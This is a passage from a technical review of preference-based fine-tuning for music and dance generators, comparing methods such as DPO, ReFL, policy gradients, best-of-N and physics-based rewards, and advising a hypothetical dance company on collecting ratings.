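Fine-tuning improved both generators, but the small one still only matched MusicGen, except in sound quality, where it was better. MusicRL-R's margin over MusicLM was 52 points on the same measure. The gap between the two projects is weak evidence about their methods, because MusicLM may have had more room for improvement.

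The automatic measures alone would have been misleading. The large model's Fréchet distance from real music rose from 5.0 to 11.3, although listeners liked its music more than before. The small model's text score fell from 0.29 to 0.28 on a public set of captions, even though that score was one of the three rewards and listeners thought the model's music fitted the prompts better than before.

Other experiments, judged only by automatic scores, help show which parts of the method matter. Training on the preferred clips alone lowered predicted production quality slightly below the original model's, so the rejected clips seem essential. Choosing pairs by the text score alone made the tempo less steady, but adding the other two scores made it steadier than the original model's.

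### Training on new clips

DPO doesn't always work well on flow-matching models. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to one such model, ACE-Step, in *Rubric-Based Optimization for Text-to-Music Generation* and found that automatic scores hardly changed. They used AI models instead of human raters to score audio against a written rubric covering seven qualities, including melody, structure and production.

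They then used the same kind of rubric with DiffusionNFT, which generates a new group of clips for each prompt at every update. Each update moves the generator towards clips that score above the group's average and away from those that score below it. With the same AI rater, the gain in predicted sound aesthetics was about thirty times larger than with DPO, and the gains in text fit and song quality were two to three times larger.

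The training clips come from the current version of the generator, so the comparisons stay relevant as it improves, whereas DPO's pairs all come from the version before training. Wang, Yang and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in several other ways, and say they can't tell which difference matters. The number and choice of pairs may also explain part of DPO's weak result. *MR-FlowDPO* used 90,000 pairs, chosen for their wide margins, while ACE-Step had at most about 17,700, since each of 4,416 captions gave no more than four.

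Seven listeners preferred the best DiffusionNFT version to the original in 36 of 52 judgements (69%). This result would be unlikely by chance if the judgements were independent. But the 95% interval that allows for differences among listeners and captions runs from 48% to 89%, which includes 50%, so a larger test is needed to confirm the gain.

The same researchers tried DPO on MusicGen-small, a token model, ranking its clips by one of three automatic scores at a time. Each score improved when they trained on it, but at least one of the other two always got worse. Training on pairs ranked by the rubric raised all three, but only slightly. Developers who rely on automatic rewards have good reason to combine several.

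### Passing the reward's gradient into the generator

A reward model is a neural network, so developers can calculate how a small change in any part of a clip would change its score. If they connect the generator's output to the reward model, they can extend this calculation to the generator's weights and adjust them to raise the score. This method uses information about how to change each part of the clip, whereas a policy gradient uses only the clip's overall score.

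Alibaba's team used one such method, ReFL, on WanSong, a diffusion model with nearly 25 billion parameters that makes songs of up to five minutes. According to the *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (August 2026), the team chose separate prompts to collect judgements for each of its three reward models (musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt).

WanSong's training used DPO first and ReFL second, because their weaknesses differ. DPO trains the generator at every noise level, including the early steps in which a song takes its overall shape. But its loss depends only on the gap between two clips, so the loss can fall while the preferred clip becomes less likely, provided the rejected clip's likelihood falls faster. ReFL trains the generator directly towards a higher score, but it only works in the late steps, when little noise remains, because earlier there isn't yet a song for the reward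 model to judge. ReFL therefore mostly improves fine detail, and the team also found it more prone to exploiting the reward model's errors.

The order makes sense, but the published results don't show that it worked, because they compare the finished system with competitors instead of with the version before DPO and ReFL. On SongEval's musicality score, WanSong gets 4.55 and Suno V5 gets 4.56. On a musicality scorer that Alibaba's team trained, WanSong gets 5.49 and the next best system gets 4.31. The team argues that its scorer is more dependable because it was trained on 80,000 annotated songs. But a scorer from the same team may favor the same qualities as the reward models that trained WanSong, so independent listeners would be a better check.

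### Giving the generator the score as an input

Developers can also use the reward during ordinary training by giving the generator each clip's score along with its caption. The generator learns what low- and high-scoring music sounds like, and users then ask for a high score. *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026), a paper from some of TuneJury's creators, applied this method to a small flow-matching model with 120 million parameters.

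They cut a public music collection into about 535,000 ten-second clips, removed the vocals and scored every clip with TuneJury. During training, they left the score blank in one example out of ten, so the model learned to predict both with and without the score. At generation time, they could exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. EDGE uses the same kind of guidance to make its dances follow the music more closely.

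This method has no KL penalty, but the training data limits how far the model can drift from real music. If the model learned perfectly, asking for a score of 2 would produce the kind of real music that scores 2. That limit disappears if a user asks for a score higher than any training clip reached.

The score worked as a control after this first stage. Raising the requested score from 0 to 2 increased TuneJury's average score for the output from 0.16 to 0.47. At requested scores above 3, the gains shrank and the Fréchet distance from real music grew.

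The team then fine-tuned the model on the best of its own clips, which raised the average score much further but left the control almost useless. Requests between 0 and 6 gave average scores within 0.05 of each other. A short round of DPO afterward, on 2,000 pairs chosen for fit to the text, made no measurable difference.

When the team scored the full recordings, vocals included, the generator learned to add voice-like sounds to instrumental music, apparently because TuneJury's score partly reflected singing. Scoring only the instrumental part reduced the Fréchet distance from 0.515 to 0.337.

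The whole project took about 40 hours on one graphics processor, so a small team could use the method. But its results are the weakest evidence so far about what people like, because TuneJury's score was both the training reward and the measure of improvement. The other measures were text fit and Fréchet distance.

### Leaving the generator unchanged

Best-of-N selection changes which clips people hear without changing the generator. The KL divergence of the selected clips' distribution from the generator's is log N − (N − 1)/N, provided no two clips have the same score. To derive this, let u be the share of all possible clips that score below a given clip. For a random clip, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For the best of N, the probability density of u is N × u^(N−1), because the other N − 1 clips must all score lower. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the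 selected clips gives the formula.

The divergence is 0.64 for the best of 4, 1.2 for the best of 8 and 2.5 for the best of 32. The earlier generator that stopped making slow dances had a divergence of 0.69. Best-of-N is fairly safe because its divergence grows so slowly that reaching 10 would take about 60,000 clips for every one delivered.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with TuneJury on four generators, using 100 prompts and up to 32 clips per prompt. The average TuneJury score kept rising, which was inevitable because the best of 32 clips can't score lower than the best of the first 16. But the gains shrank, from 0.18–0.29 points when going from 4 clips to 8 to 0.06–0.14 points when going from 16 to 32. Under the Bradley–Terry model, only 51.5–53.6% of listeners would prefer the clip chosen from 32 to the one chosen from 16, and finding it requires generating twice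 as many clips. An automatic measure of text fit also rose. Listeners haven't confirmed these gains, and CMI-RM's mixed results with best-of-N are a reason for caution.

With diffusion and flow-matching models, developers can also search for starting noise that leads to a better clip. Kim, Lee and colleagues generated a clip in eight steps, scored it with TuneJury, followed the gradient back through all eight steps and adjusted the starting noise to raise the score. They did this five times per clip, without changing the generator's weights.

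| Generator | TuneJury score | Distance from real music | Fit to text | Prompts improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → +0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | +0.16 → +0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

The distance here is the MAUVE Audio Divergence, which sorts clips into groups of similar sounds and compares how many generated and real clips fall into each group. TangoFlux moved closer to real music and followed its prompts better, while Stable Audio Open Small got worse on both. TangoFlux started with a much lower score, so the easiest way to raise it may have been to make its output more like ordinary music. Stable Audio Open Small had less to gain from this, and its higher score probably came partly from features that TuneJury rewards by mistake. This explanation is a guess, since it is based on only two generators,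 and only 30 prompts for the second.

The search can also produce clips outside the original generator's range more easily than best-of-N can. Best-of-N draws random noise of the kind the generator was trained on. Following a gradient can push the noise to values that random draws would almost never produce, and the generator wasn't trained to turn those into music. Each clip also requires five full runs with gradients, so developers would need to show that the search beats generating more clips and choosing the best.

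### Which gains listeners confirmed

Every method here raised some automatic score, but only some of the gains have passed a listening test.

| Method | Reward | Listeners' verdict on the change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, MusicRL-R | Automatic quality and text scores | Preferred, 83% of decided judgements |
| Policy gradient, MusicRL-U | Public's votes | Preferred, 74% |
| Policy gradient, MusicRL-RU | Both in sequence | Preferred, 87% |
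| DPO, *MR-FlowDPO* | Three automatic scores | Preferred, by 25 and 17 points |
| DiffusionNFT, ACE-Step | AI model with a rubric | Preferred in 36 of 52 judgements |
| DPO and ReFL, WanSong | Three models of human preferences | Automatic scores only |
| Score as an input | TuneJury | Automatic scores only |
| Best-of-N with TuneJury | TuneJury | Automatic scores only |
| Starting-noise search | TuneJury | Automatic scores only |

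In this table, only MusicRL-U and MusicRL-RU were both tuned on a reward learned from people's musical preferences and compared with the untuned generator in a listening test. The evidence that listeners' votes can improve a music generator therefore comes mostly from work in 2024 and from DRAGON's smaller reward model. Newer rewards fitted to votes may work as well or better, but their developers have mostly measured them with other models.

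A basic check with 100 judgements would take about 42 minutes at 25 seconds per judgement, the rate used in the dance company's budget. This number of judgements is just enough to distinguish a 60–40 preference from an even split, as long as they are spread over many prompts and several listeners.

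## Fine-tuning a dance or motion generator on the reward

Developers can fine-tune dance generators with most of the methods used for music. The bigger difference is that most published dance projects built their rewards from deliberate mistakes, recordings of human dancers or the laws of physics, instead of asking people what they liked. The rewards that do come from human choices were developed for everyday movements such as walking and drinking.

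### A ranking made from noise

Wang and colleagues built the reward for their 2023 system, E3D2, without any raters. They took a copy of Bailando that had been trained only by imitation and made it worse by giving it a fixed chance, at each step, of picking a random movement instead of the one it had learned. The five noise levels were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

They cut the resulting dances into snippets and paired snippets that had different noise levels. They then fitted a reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, always treating the less noisy snippet as the better one. Finally, they fine-tuned the clean generator with a policy gradient and a small KL penalty.

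The team measured the result on 40 dances of 20 seconds each. The Fréchet distance to real dances fell from 28.6 to 26.3 on features that describe speed and energy, and from 9.95 to 8.94 on features that describe poses. Variety on the speed and energy features rose from 6.3 to 8.0, close to the 8.2 of real dances. Beat alignment hardly changed. These automatic measures don't show whether audiences would like the dances more.

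The reward may have increased variety because noisy dances resemble one another. On the training songs, variety fell from 8.0 at 2% noise to 4.4 at 25%. A reward model that learns to score noisy dances low will therefore tend to score varied movement higher.

The reward model ranked about 97% of pairs correctly, even for songs it hadn't been trained on, but the task was easy. Making a quarter of the movements random nearly tripled the Fréchet distance. The paired snippets could also come from different songs, so the model could probably succeed by spotting random movements and ignoring the music. It never had to rank two clean dances, as it must once the generator makes few obvious mistakes.

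Wang and colleagues checked their assumption by confirming that more noise generally worsened the automatic measures. They also describe a fine-tuned dance that includes a Thomas flair, a difficult street-dance move that was in the training data but that the imitation generator didn't produce. The example is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the reward model learned to score difficult moves higher, because the noise ranking contains no information about difficulty.

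The paper also proves that fine-tuning will improve on imitation if the reward's errors are small compared with the room for improvement. Checking this condition would require the true reward, which the team did not know. The condition also divides the largest error by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. The team trained with γ = 1, which makes this term infinite, so the theorem as stated does not guarantee any improvement for their system.

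### Matching movement to music

A reward for matching the beat is easy to write, but it can make other aspects of the dance worse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same Bailando generator on beat alignment alone. The alignment score rose from 0.222 to 0.244, close to the 0.248 of real dances, but the variety of poses fell from 6.2 to 3.6 and the Fréchet distance on the pose features more than doubled.

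A higher alignment score may not mean that a dance fits its song. *AHEADance* reports that the score can't distinguish real dances paired with their own music from real dances paired with other songs. The paper's learned measure of fit did better, scoring a dance's own music higher in 69% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%.

*May the Dance be with You* (Ahn, 2024) also learns a reward for how well motion fits the music instead of using a hand-written rule. It aims to teach machines that don't look human to dance. Joint rotations from human dancers don't transfer to these machines, so the reward uses optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moves between two video frames.

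Ahn trained one network to summarise optical flow and another to summarise music, using 1,200 videos of human dancers. Training made the two summaries more similar when the movement and music occurred together than when they didn't. The reward for a machine's movement is the similarity between the summary of its optical flow and the summary of the music playing at that moment. Nobody rated the videos, so the reward reflects how dancers move to music but not which dances people find beautiful.

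The learners were a simulated robot arm and a simulated cart with a swinging pole. Fifty people each watched nine pairs of 30-second dances and chose the one that danced better to the music. The cart's learned dances won 116 of 150 votes (77%) against a simpler method that directly copied a human dancer's optical flow. The arm's learned dances won 199 of 300 votes (66%) against that method and another that changed the arm's movement at random on every beat. The random method had scored higher on beat alignment than the arm's learned dances (0.247 against 0.208), so again the score did not predict what people preferred.

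The advantage was smaller with unfamiliar music. Dances made with the learned reward won 75% of votes on the six songs from the training collection and 59% on three pop songs from outside it. Three songs are too few to establish how well the reward transfers. Ahn also points out that the dances resemble improvisation and lack the repeated key movements that give human choreography its structure. The reward scores one moment at a time, so it does little to encourage planned repetition.

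*EasyTune* (2026) uses a similar approach to make movement match written descriptions. It starts with a network that retrieves recorded motions from text. When the network retrieves the wrong motion, the method treats the correct recording as preferred and the wrong one as rejected, then trains a reward model on these pairs, so it needs no human labels. The same idea could work with songs in place of text, but several dances may suit a song equally well, so rejecting all but the recorded one could teach the reward model to penalise good choreography.

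People have rated the output of some generators fine-tuned on text rewards. In *MotionRFT* (2026), five participants rated each motion generated from 100 text prompts. The fine-tuned generator scored higher than the original on fit to the text, fidelity and smoothness over time, but these criteria don't cover choreography either.

### Rewards from a physics simulator

A generator that works only with joint rotations doesn't account for how much space the body takes up. *Skeleton2Stage* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned EDGE to stop feet from sliding or floating and hands from passing through legs. The rewards didn't come from human judgments of beauty, though 40 people judged the finished dances.

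The main reward measures how closely a simulated body can copy a dance in a physics simulator. The team trained a controller to make the body copy any dance it receives. The body is solid and subject to gravity, so if the dance puts a hand through a thigh, the simulated hand stops at the thigh. The copy then differs from the original, which lowers the reward. A second reward penalises distance between the floor and the dancer's lowest joint.

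Developers can't calculate how a small change in the dance would change the simulator's output, so they can't pass the reward's gradient back into the generator. Jia and colleagues used a policy gradient instead, treating each of EDGE's 50 denoising steps as a decision. Each step's probability is easy to compute, unlike that of a finished dance, so training can make the steps that led to a high reward more likely. Each update used 2,048 newly generated dances. The team measured each reward relative to the average for its song, so a song that is hard to dance to didn't lower the scores of all its dances.

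A dancer who barely moves makes few physical mistakes, so fine-tuning on the physical rewards reduced movement by almost a third. The team then added a reward for speed and acceleration, which restored nearly all of the lost movement.

| Measure | EDGE | Fine-tuned without the movement reward | Fully fine-tuned | Real dances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of movement | 0.474 | 0.336 | 0.467 | 0.488 |
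| Body parts passing through each other | 176 | – | 90 | 135 |
| Distance between feet and floor | 11.9 | – | 2.5 | 4.9 |

On these measures, the fully fine-tuned dances have fewer physical faults than the recordings of real dancers, so lowering the numbers further wouldn't necessarily make the dances more realistic. The floor reward could also discourage jumping, because its formula makes no exception for dancers in mid-air. The team does exempt predicted jumps from a related correction applied during generation.

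Raters preferred the fine-tuned dances to EDGE's 70% of the time. The reported percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 votes per comparison, one per participant. If so, the true rate of preference over EDGE could be between about 56% and 84%. The fine-tuned dances won 47.5% of comparisons with real dances, so the test showed no clear difference between the two. The fine-tuned generator's movements remained similar to EDGE's, so much of the improvement probably came from removing faults. This suggests that physical faults reduce people's enjoyment of a dance, but it doesn't show that a physical reward can be used to pick the better of two faultless dances.

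Physical rewards helped other dance generators as well. They raised the beat-alignment score of Bailando++, a later version of Bailando, from 0.220 to 0.247 without any reward for matching the music. Fine-tuning on beat alignment itself raised the score only to 0.238 and made foot contact worse.

Developers can also leave the generator unchanged and use a simulator to correct each dance as it is generated. Jia and colleagues tried this with an existing method, PhysDiff. With one correction, each dance took 30 seconds to make, compared with three seconds for the fine-tuned generator, and the simulated dancer sometimes slipped or fell. With four corrections, only 45% of attempts succeeded. Fine-tuning therefore seems the better choice for a company that plans to make many dances.

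### Training on MotionCritic

MotionCritic is the main published movement reward fitted to human choices, though its raters mostly looked for faults and never judged dance. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* used it to fine-tune MDM, a diffusion model, on 12 actions. Each iteration had five steps:

1. Update the generator on real recordings, as in its original training.
2. Start a new motion from random noise and run the usual denoising process, stopping at a random step in the range 700 to 900 out of 1,000.
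3. Have the generator predict the finished motion from there in one jump.
4. Score the prediction with MotionCritic and pass the gradient back through that jump to the generator's weights.
5. Add a KL penalty for differing from the prediction made in the previous iteration.

The single jump saves memory and time because the computer doesn't have to track gradients through hundreds of denoising steps. The team chose the range in which MotionCritic's score rises fastest.

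The KL penalty here limits how much the generator changes in one iteration, whereas the one in the standard objective measures distance from the original generator. Many small changes can still move the generator far from the original, but the updates on real recordings help limit this drift.

The team also stopped rewarding scores above 12, roughly the highest that real motions receive. Without this limit, the generator raised its average score by getting extremely high scores on a few motions, while its overall performance fell. The published loss is −σ(12 − s), where s is MotionCritic's score and σ is the logistic function. Its sign is presumably a misprint, because minimising the loss as written would lower the score.

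The table shows how the generator changed. Action accuracy is the share of motions that a classifier recognises as the requested action.

| Training step | MotionCritic score | Fréchet distance | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 0.98 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 0.88 |

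Most of the increase in MotionCritic's score came in the first 100 steps. Up to step 600, action accuracy was unchanged and the Fréchet distance stayed low. By step 800, the classifier failed to recognise 12% of motions, up from 2%, and the Fréchet distance had nearly tripled.

Yet the paper reports that people's ratings improved throughout fine-tuning, including between steps 600 and 800. Five students compared pairs of motions from different stages and chose the better one, or said they were almost the same. They couldn't see which action the generator had been asked to perform. If a request for "drink" produced a graceful wave, they could reasonably prefer it to a clumsy drinking motion. The movements may therefore have become more natural while matching the requests less well. MotionCritic's score can't reflect this mismatch either, because the model doesn't receive the request as input.

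The rise in Fréchet distance is less worrying than the fall in action accuracy, because moving away from the reference recordings doesn't necessarily make the motions worse. The recordings come from the HumanAct12 dataset, which has quality problems. In a separate test of 120 pairs, people preferred MDM's motions to these recordings in 62.5% of cases, preferred the recordings in 16%, and found the rest too similar to call.

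Stopping at step 600 is still better than stopping at step 800, unless the request doesn't matter. MotionCritic's score was slightly lower at step 800, so it gives no reason to continue. The students' continued preference is a reason to run a larger test, this time with the requests visible. The dance company runs the same risk if its reward model doesn't account for the song.

### Several rewards at once

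One way to prevent this loss is to also reward how well the motion fits the request. *MotionRL* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a text-to-motion token generator on three rewards. MotionCritic supplies the human-preference reward, the only one based on people's aesthetic judgments. The other two come from networks trained on pairs of texts and recorded motions. One measures how closely a motion matches its text, and the other measures how closely it resembles the recording made for that text.

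Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing fixed weights for the three rewards, which can make training unstable. For each text, the generator makes a batch of motions. The team discards any motion that another in the batch equals on all three rewards and beats on at least one. Only the remaining motions, called the Pareto set, are used to update the generator. For example, suppose three motions receive these scores:

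| Motion | Fit to text | Resemblance to recording | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

B is discarded because A is at least as good in every respect. C stays because it has the highest preference score, although it hardly matches the text. The rule removes motions that are clearly worse than another, but it can keep a motion that scores high on one measure and low on the rest. If the company wants every dance to fit its song, it should set a minimum score for fit instead of relying on this rule.

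The generator then learns by policy gradient, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original generator. This method doesn't use MotionCritic's gradient, which may be an advantage because MotionCritic's scores change abruptly. Liu and colleagues also add a token to each text marking which reward to emphasise, so users can later ask for better text fit or more natural movement without retraining the generator. They report improvements in text fit, motion quality and human preference, supported by user studies.

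The reward for resembling a recording would be a poor choice for choreography, because it would penalise a generated dance that differs completely from the recorded one, even though that dance may suit the song just as well. The company could replace this reward with a physical one, which leaves more freedom in the choice of movements.

### Does MotionCritic recognise a good dance?

Jia and colleagues scored several dance generators with MotionCritic and had people compare them with the fine-tuned EDGE. They had not used MotionCritic as a training reward, so its scores are a separate check. The fine-tuned EDGE scored 2.26 and the original scored −4.10, and raters also preferred the fine-tuned version. But MotionCritic was much less useful for ranking the other generators.

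| Generator | Share of votes against fine-tuned EDGE | MotionCritic score |
|---|---|---|
| PAMD | 37.5% | −5.00 |
| EDGE | 30% | −4.10 |
| FACT | 22.5% | −4.87 |
| Bailando++ | 20% | −2.98 |
| DanceBA | 20% | −3.74 |
| Bailando | 15% | −9.88 |

Bailando came last in both MotionCritic score and rater votes. But PAMD, which did best with raters, had the second-lowest MotionCritic score, while Bailando++ and DanceBA had the two highest scores and won only a fifth of their votes. With about 40 votes per comparison, chance could explain some of the differences in the middle of the table. Still, the results give no sign that MotionCritic can rank dances once the worst faults are gone, which isn't surprising, since it wasn't trained on dances.

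### Few data from dancers

There seems to be no public dataset of human preferences between generated dances large enough to train a reward model, and no published music-to-dance generator fine-tuned on such preferences. The closest work with DPO is *YingVideo-MV* (2025), which generates music videos and takes its training pairs from automatic scores for synchronisation, hand quality and general video quality. Despite their names, DanceGRPO tunes image and video generators, and *RewardDance* (2025) describes a reward for visual generation in general.

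Researchers have mostly asked dancers and other viewers to test finished systems. In *MACE-Dance* (2025), 40 people with dance backgrounds ranked eight-second dances on criteria including synchronisation, quality and creativity. In *CustomDance* (2026), 25 participants ranked four dances made for the same music and written description. They judged fit to the music, fit to the description and overall quality. In *DanceCrafter* (2026), experts helped prepare the training data by checking whether written descriptions matched the movements, but they did not judge whether the dances were good.

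Developers could turn such rankings into training pairs, but most of the rankings compare different generators. For fine-tuning, they would need to ask the same questions about several dances from one generator.

*CoMPAS3D* (2025) is a good starting point for the questions. Its participants scored salsa clips on six qualities taken from partnered salsa competition judging, then ranked the clips overall. Each person completed 12 trials of three clips, which yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The dance company could adapt the criteria to its own style and ask both dancers and audience members. It would still need to ask which clip people prefer overall, because a dance can meet every competition criterion and still be dull.

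The human-trained rewards available today mostly measure how natural the movement looks, not how good the choreography is. The company can use MotionCritic or a physics simulator to remove broken dances before its raters see them, so that its 3,600 judgments would go towards differences that existing rewards don't measure. If the company fine-tunes on the resulting reward model, it should save a copy of the generator every 100 steps and have people compare the copies with the music playing, because they may not prefer the highest-scoring copy.

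## Repeating the cycle of rating and training

A reward model learns from clips that the generator made before fine-tuning, but during fine-tuning it has to score new ones. The mismatch grows as training succeeds. Suppose the dance company spends its whole budget on 1,200 random pairs from the original generator, and fine-tuning then produces mostly dances that the reward model would have ranked in the top tenth of the original generator's dances. Only one random pair in a hundred has both dances in that top tenth, so the company would have about 12 pairs, or 36 votes, comparing dances like the ones the reward model now mostly scores. If fine-tuning continues to the top hundredth, the company would probably have no such pairs.

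The remedy is to have people rate the output of each new version of the generator, which provides on-policy ratings. MusicRL had none because the public had rated a different version of MusicLM from the one the team fine-tuned, which merged two stages of generation to simplify reinforcement learning. Cideron and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually release each fine-tuned version to users and train the next on their votes.

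There is little direct evidence from music or dance about how much extra rounds of human ratings help. The closest is the ACE-Step experiment with newly generated clips, but an AI model rated them. The main argument for several rounds is therefore the shortage of relevant votes.

### Judging every generation

In interactive evolution, people judge at every step and there is no reward model to go out of date. A program produces a set of candidates, a person scores them or picks favourites, and the program combines and alters the favourites to make the next generation. Takagi's *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2002) surveyed about 250 papers on the method, 17 of them on music.

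Takagi reports that fatigue limits a search to about 10 or 20 generations. Each generation also has to be small. People can view several pictures on one screen, but they hear sounds and watch moving images one after another, so memory limits how many they can compare. One art program in the survey shows 20 pictures per generation, or 200–400 over 10 to 20 generations. Each of the dance company's raters would see a similar number of dances, 300 in 150 pairs, but a dance takes far longer to judge than a picture.

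Inconsistent ratings seem to matter less than fatigue. Takagi cites simulations in which adding realistic fluctuations to the scores had almost no effect on the search. He explains that users usually want something from a broad region of good results, and that differences they can't notice don't matter.

Listening time is a separate limit. *GenJam Populi* (Biles and Eign, 1995) describes a program that improvises jazz solos while a listener types "g" for good or "b" for bad. Each keystroke raises or lowers the score of the bar and phrase being played, allowing for the listener's reaction time. At a one-day technology fair, passers-by each rated between one chorus and about a dozen solos, and together they bred about 15 generations from a random start. Fresh listeners could replace tired ones, but every solo still had to be played in real time.

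Biles and Eign also let whole audiences vote. Each person held up the green side of a card for music they liked and the red side for music they disliked, and Biles typed in the verdict based on how much of each colour he saw. A larger audience gives a better estimate of opinion about each phrase, but it hears no more phrases than one listener would. Many people also couldn't believe the task was so simple and invented more complicated ideas of how the program worked. If the dance company's raters know that their answers train a generator, they might do the same and vote for what they think it should learn. The company should tell them to choose the dance they would rather watch.

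A neural network trained on listeners' ratings of GenJam's music was meant to relieve them of the rating, but the attempt failed. Biles later changed GenJam so that it no longer needed any explicit measure of how good the music it produced was.

Others tried to make the judging easier. The survey *AI Methods in Algorithmic Composition* (2014) describes a system that played short melodies in a continuous stream while the user gave a yes-or-no signal. Another system limited the number of generations and started from reasonably good melodies instead of random ones. *Paired Comparisons-based Interactive Differential Evolution* (2009) proposes comparing two candidates at a time, which it describes as much less tiring than comparing a whole generation.

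Sharing the work among users helps a search go further. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) argues that most significant discoveries lie beyond what one user can reach in a session. It describes systems with many contributors, some of which let a user continue from a promising result that somebody else found. *Deep Interactive Evolution* (2018) instead restricts the search to one class of image, such as faces or shoes, hypothesizing that users will then spend less time exploring. A pretrained dance generator has a similar advantage, because raters don't have to guide it from random movement to dancing.

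Two experiments in Takagi's survey come closer to modern preference training. In one, a program that drew faces estimated the rating of each new drawing from its similarity to drawings the user had already rated, so it could consider more faces than it showed. In the other, a program searched by itself for rules to classify flaws in steel, and a person evaluated the rules every 100 generations. The rules changed sharply at those points. A reward model trained over several rounds of ratings combines these ideas, because the model scores most clips and people correct it at intervals.

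### A composer that learns from one listener

*Music Generation using Human-In-The-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Justus, 2025) returns to having the user judge every step. The program picks random notes from a scale chosen by the user, adds random percussion and plays the result. At each step it makes one change, such as raising, shortening or removing a note, and the user rates the new version from 1 to 10. Half the time the program makes a random change, and otherwise it makes the one with the highest expected rating. It stores the expected ratings in a table with an entry for each change to each piece, a method called tabular Q-learning. Training lasts at least 10 episodes, each starting from a new random piece.

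Thirteen people, three of whom knew music theory and composed as a hobby, tested the program. The participants' ratings rose during training, and they mostly scored the finished music well for musicality and novelty. The experts wanted better chord progressions and more expression. Justus did not compare the music with pieces changed at random, so the rise in ratings doesn't show how much the program learned. He also did not measure the participants' fatigue.

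The table is too large for a person to fill. Justus calculates that a seven-note scale allows 5,764,801 different eight-note melodies, before any choice of rhythm or percussion. At ten seconds each, playing them all once would take about 22 months without a break. Each rating in the table also applies to only one melody, and can't be used to judge another that differs by one note. A neural reward model can apply what it learns from one clip to similar clips, so it needs far fewer ratings.

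### Which pairs to show

Once the company has a first reward model, it can use the model to choose which dances its raters compare. The company might show them pairs whose outcome is hard for the model to predict, pairs of high-scoring dances, or random pairs.

A vote gives more information when the outcome is less certain. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information a vote provides about the gap between two scores is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the first clip wins. P(1 − P) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 for a pair in which one clip wins nine times in ten, so a vote on the even pair provides nearly three times as much information.

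But a prediction of 50% can mean that the model has had too little data, or that people are split. More votes would help only in the first case. The company can distinguish the two by fitting, say, five reward models to different random selections of the votes. If all five predict about 50%, another vote will probably improve them little. If they make confident but opposite predictions, the pair is worth showing to raters.

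High-scoring pairs matter because fine-tuning will produce more dances like them. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of spin, dances with that spin will rank near the top, where raters can reject them. But a model trained only on votes about high-scoring pairs would have little information about bad dances, so the company should keep its earlier votes and add the new ones to them.

Neither kind of chosen pair can show how accurate the model is overall. TuneJury, for example, did no better than chance on the test pairs with the narrowest score gaps. A company that tested its model only on uncertain pairs could conclude that a useful model was worthless. So in every round, the company needs to test the model on some random pairs that it never uses for training.

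Choosing pairs after the votes are in is more dangerous. Cideron and colleagues suggest that keeping only clear preferences could reduce noise, but if the company discards every 2–1 result, the reward model will overstate how strongly people prefer one dance to another. Suppose 70% of people prefer dance A to dance B. Three voters will all choose A 34.3% of the time and all choose B 2.7% of the time. If the company keeps only these unanimous results, A wins 93% of them, and the Bradley–Terry gap between the two dances becomes exactly three times too wide. During fine-tuning, this has the same effect as dividing the KL penalty by three.

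Kim, Lee and colleagues suspect that a similar filter, their half-point margin for SongEval pairs, harmed TuneJury. When they retrained it without SongEval, the correlation between its scores and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.63 on the PAM clips and from 0.67 to 0.72 on MusicEval. Accuracy on two sets of compared pairs hardly changed. But the experiment removed the whole dataset, so something else about SongEval, such as its long songs, may have caused the difference.

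### Old ratings

The company should keep the votes from earlier rounds. They are less relevant to the new dances, but they still show what people prefer, unless audience taste has changed. They also cover faults that the fine-tuned generator no longer produces but could produce again if the reward model stopped penalizing them.

Kim, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of mixing old and new votes by retraining a model like TuneJury on 571 older Music Arena pairs and 995 newer ones. Accuracy rose by five percentage points on pairs from February and March 2026 and by seven on pairs from April. They found no measurable loss on older pairs, but they had only 20 to test on, so each pair counted for five percentage points and only severe forgetting would have been obvious.

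Raters also need to compare dances from one version of the generator with dances from the next. If they compare original dances only with one another, and new dances only with one another, the company can't tell from the votes whether the new ones are better. The company needs comparisons between versions anyway to check whether fine-tuning worked.

### Continue or start again

After refitting the reward model, developers can continue fine-tuning the current generator or return to the original. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty shows what is at stake. After one round, the probability of a clip is proportional to

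original probability × exp(r₁/β),

where r₁ is the clip's score from the first reward model. If developers continue from this generator and measure the KL penalty from it, the result of the second round is proportional to

original probability × exp((r₁ + r₂)/β).

The first reward model's scores still count in full, including any errors. If the reward models agree, two rounds give the same result as a single round with half the KL penalty, and three rounds give the same result as a single round with a third of it. A developer who never changes β, the weight on the penalty, could therefore end up with a generator much further from the original than intended.

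Suppose the first reward model scores a spin two points too high and β is 1. After the first round, dances with the spin are about 7.4 times as common, relative to other dances, as they should be. Raters then correct the mistake, and the second model scores the spin properly. If the company restarts from the original generator, the excess disappears. If it continues from the current generator and measures the penalty from there, the excess remains, because only a score below the proper one would reduce it.

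Developers can also continue from the current generator but measure the penalty from the original. In theory, this has the same solution as restarting. It may need less computing, but if the generator has almost stopped making slow dances, training will have few of them to reinforce. For a company with a small generator and only three rounds, restarting is the safer choice.

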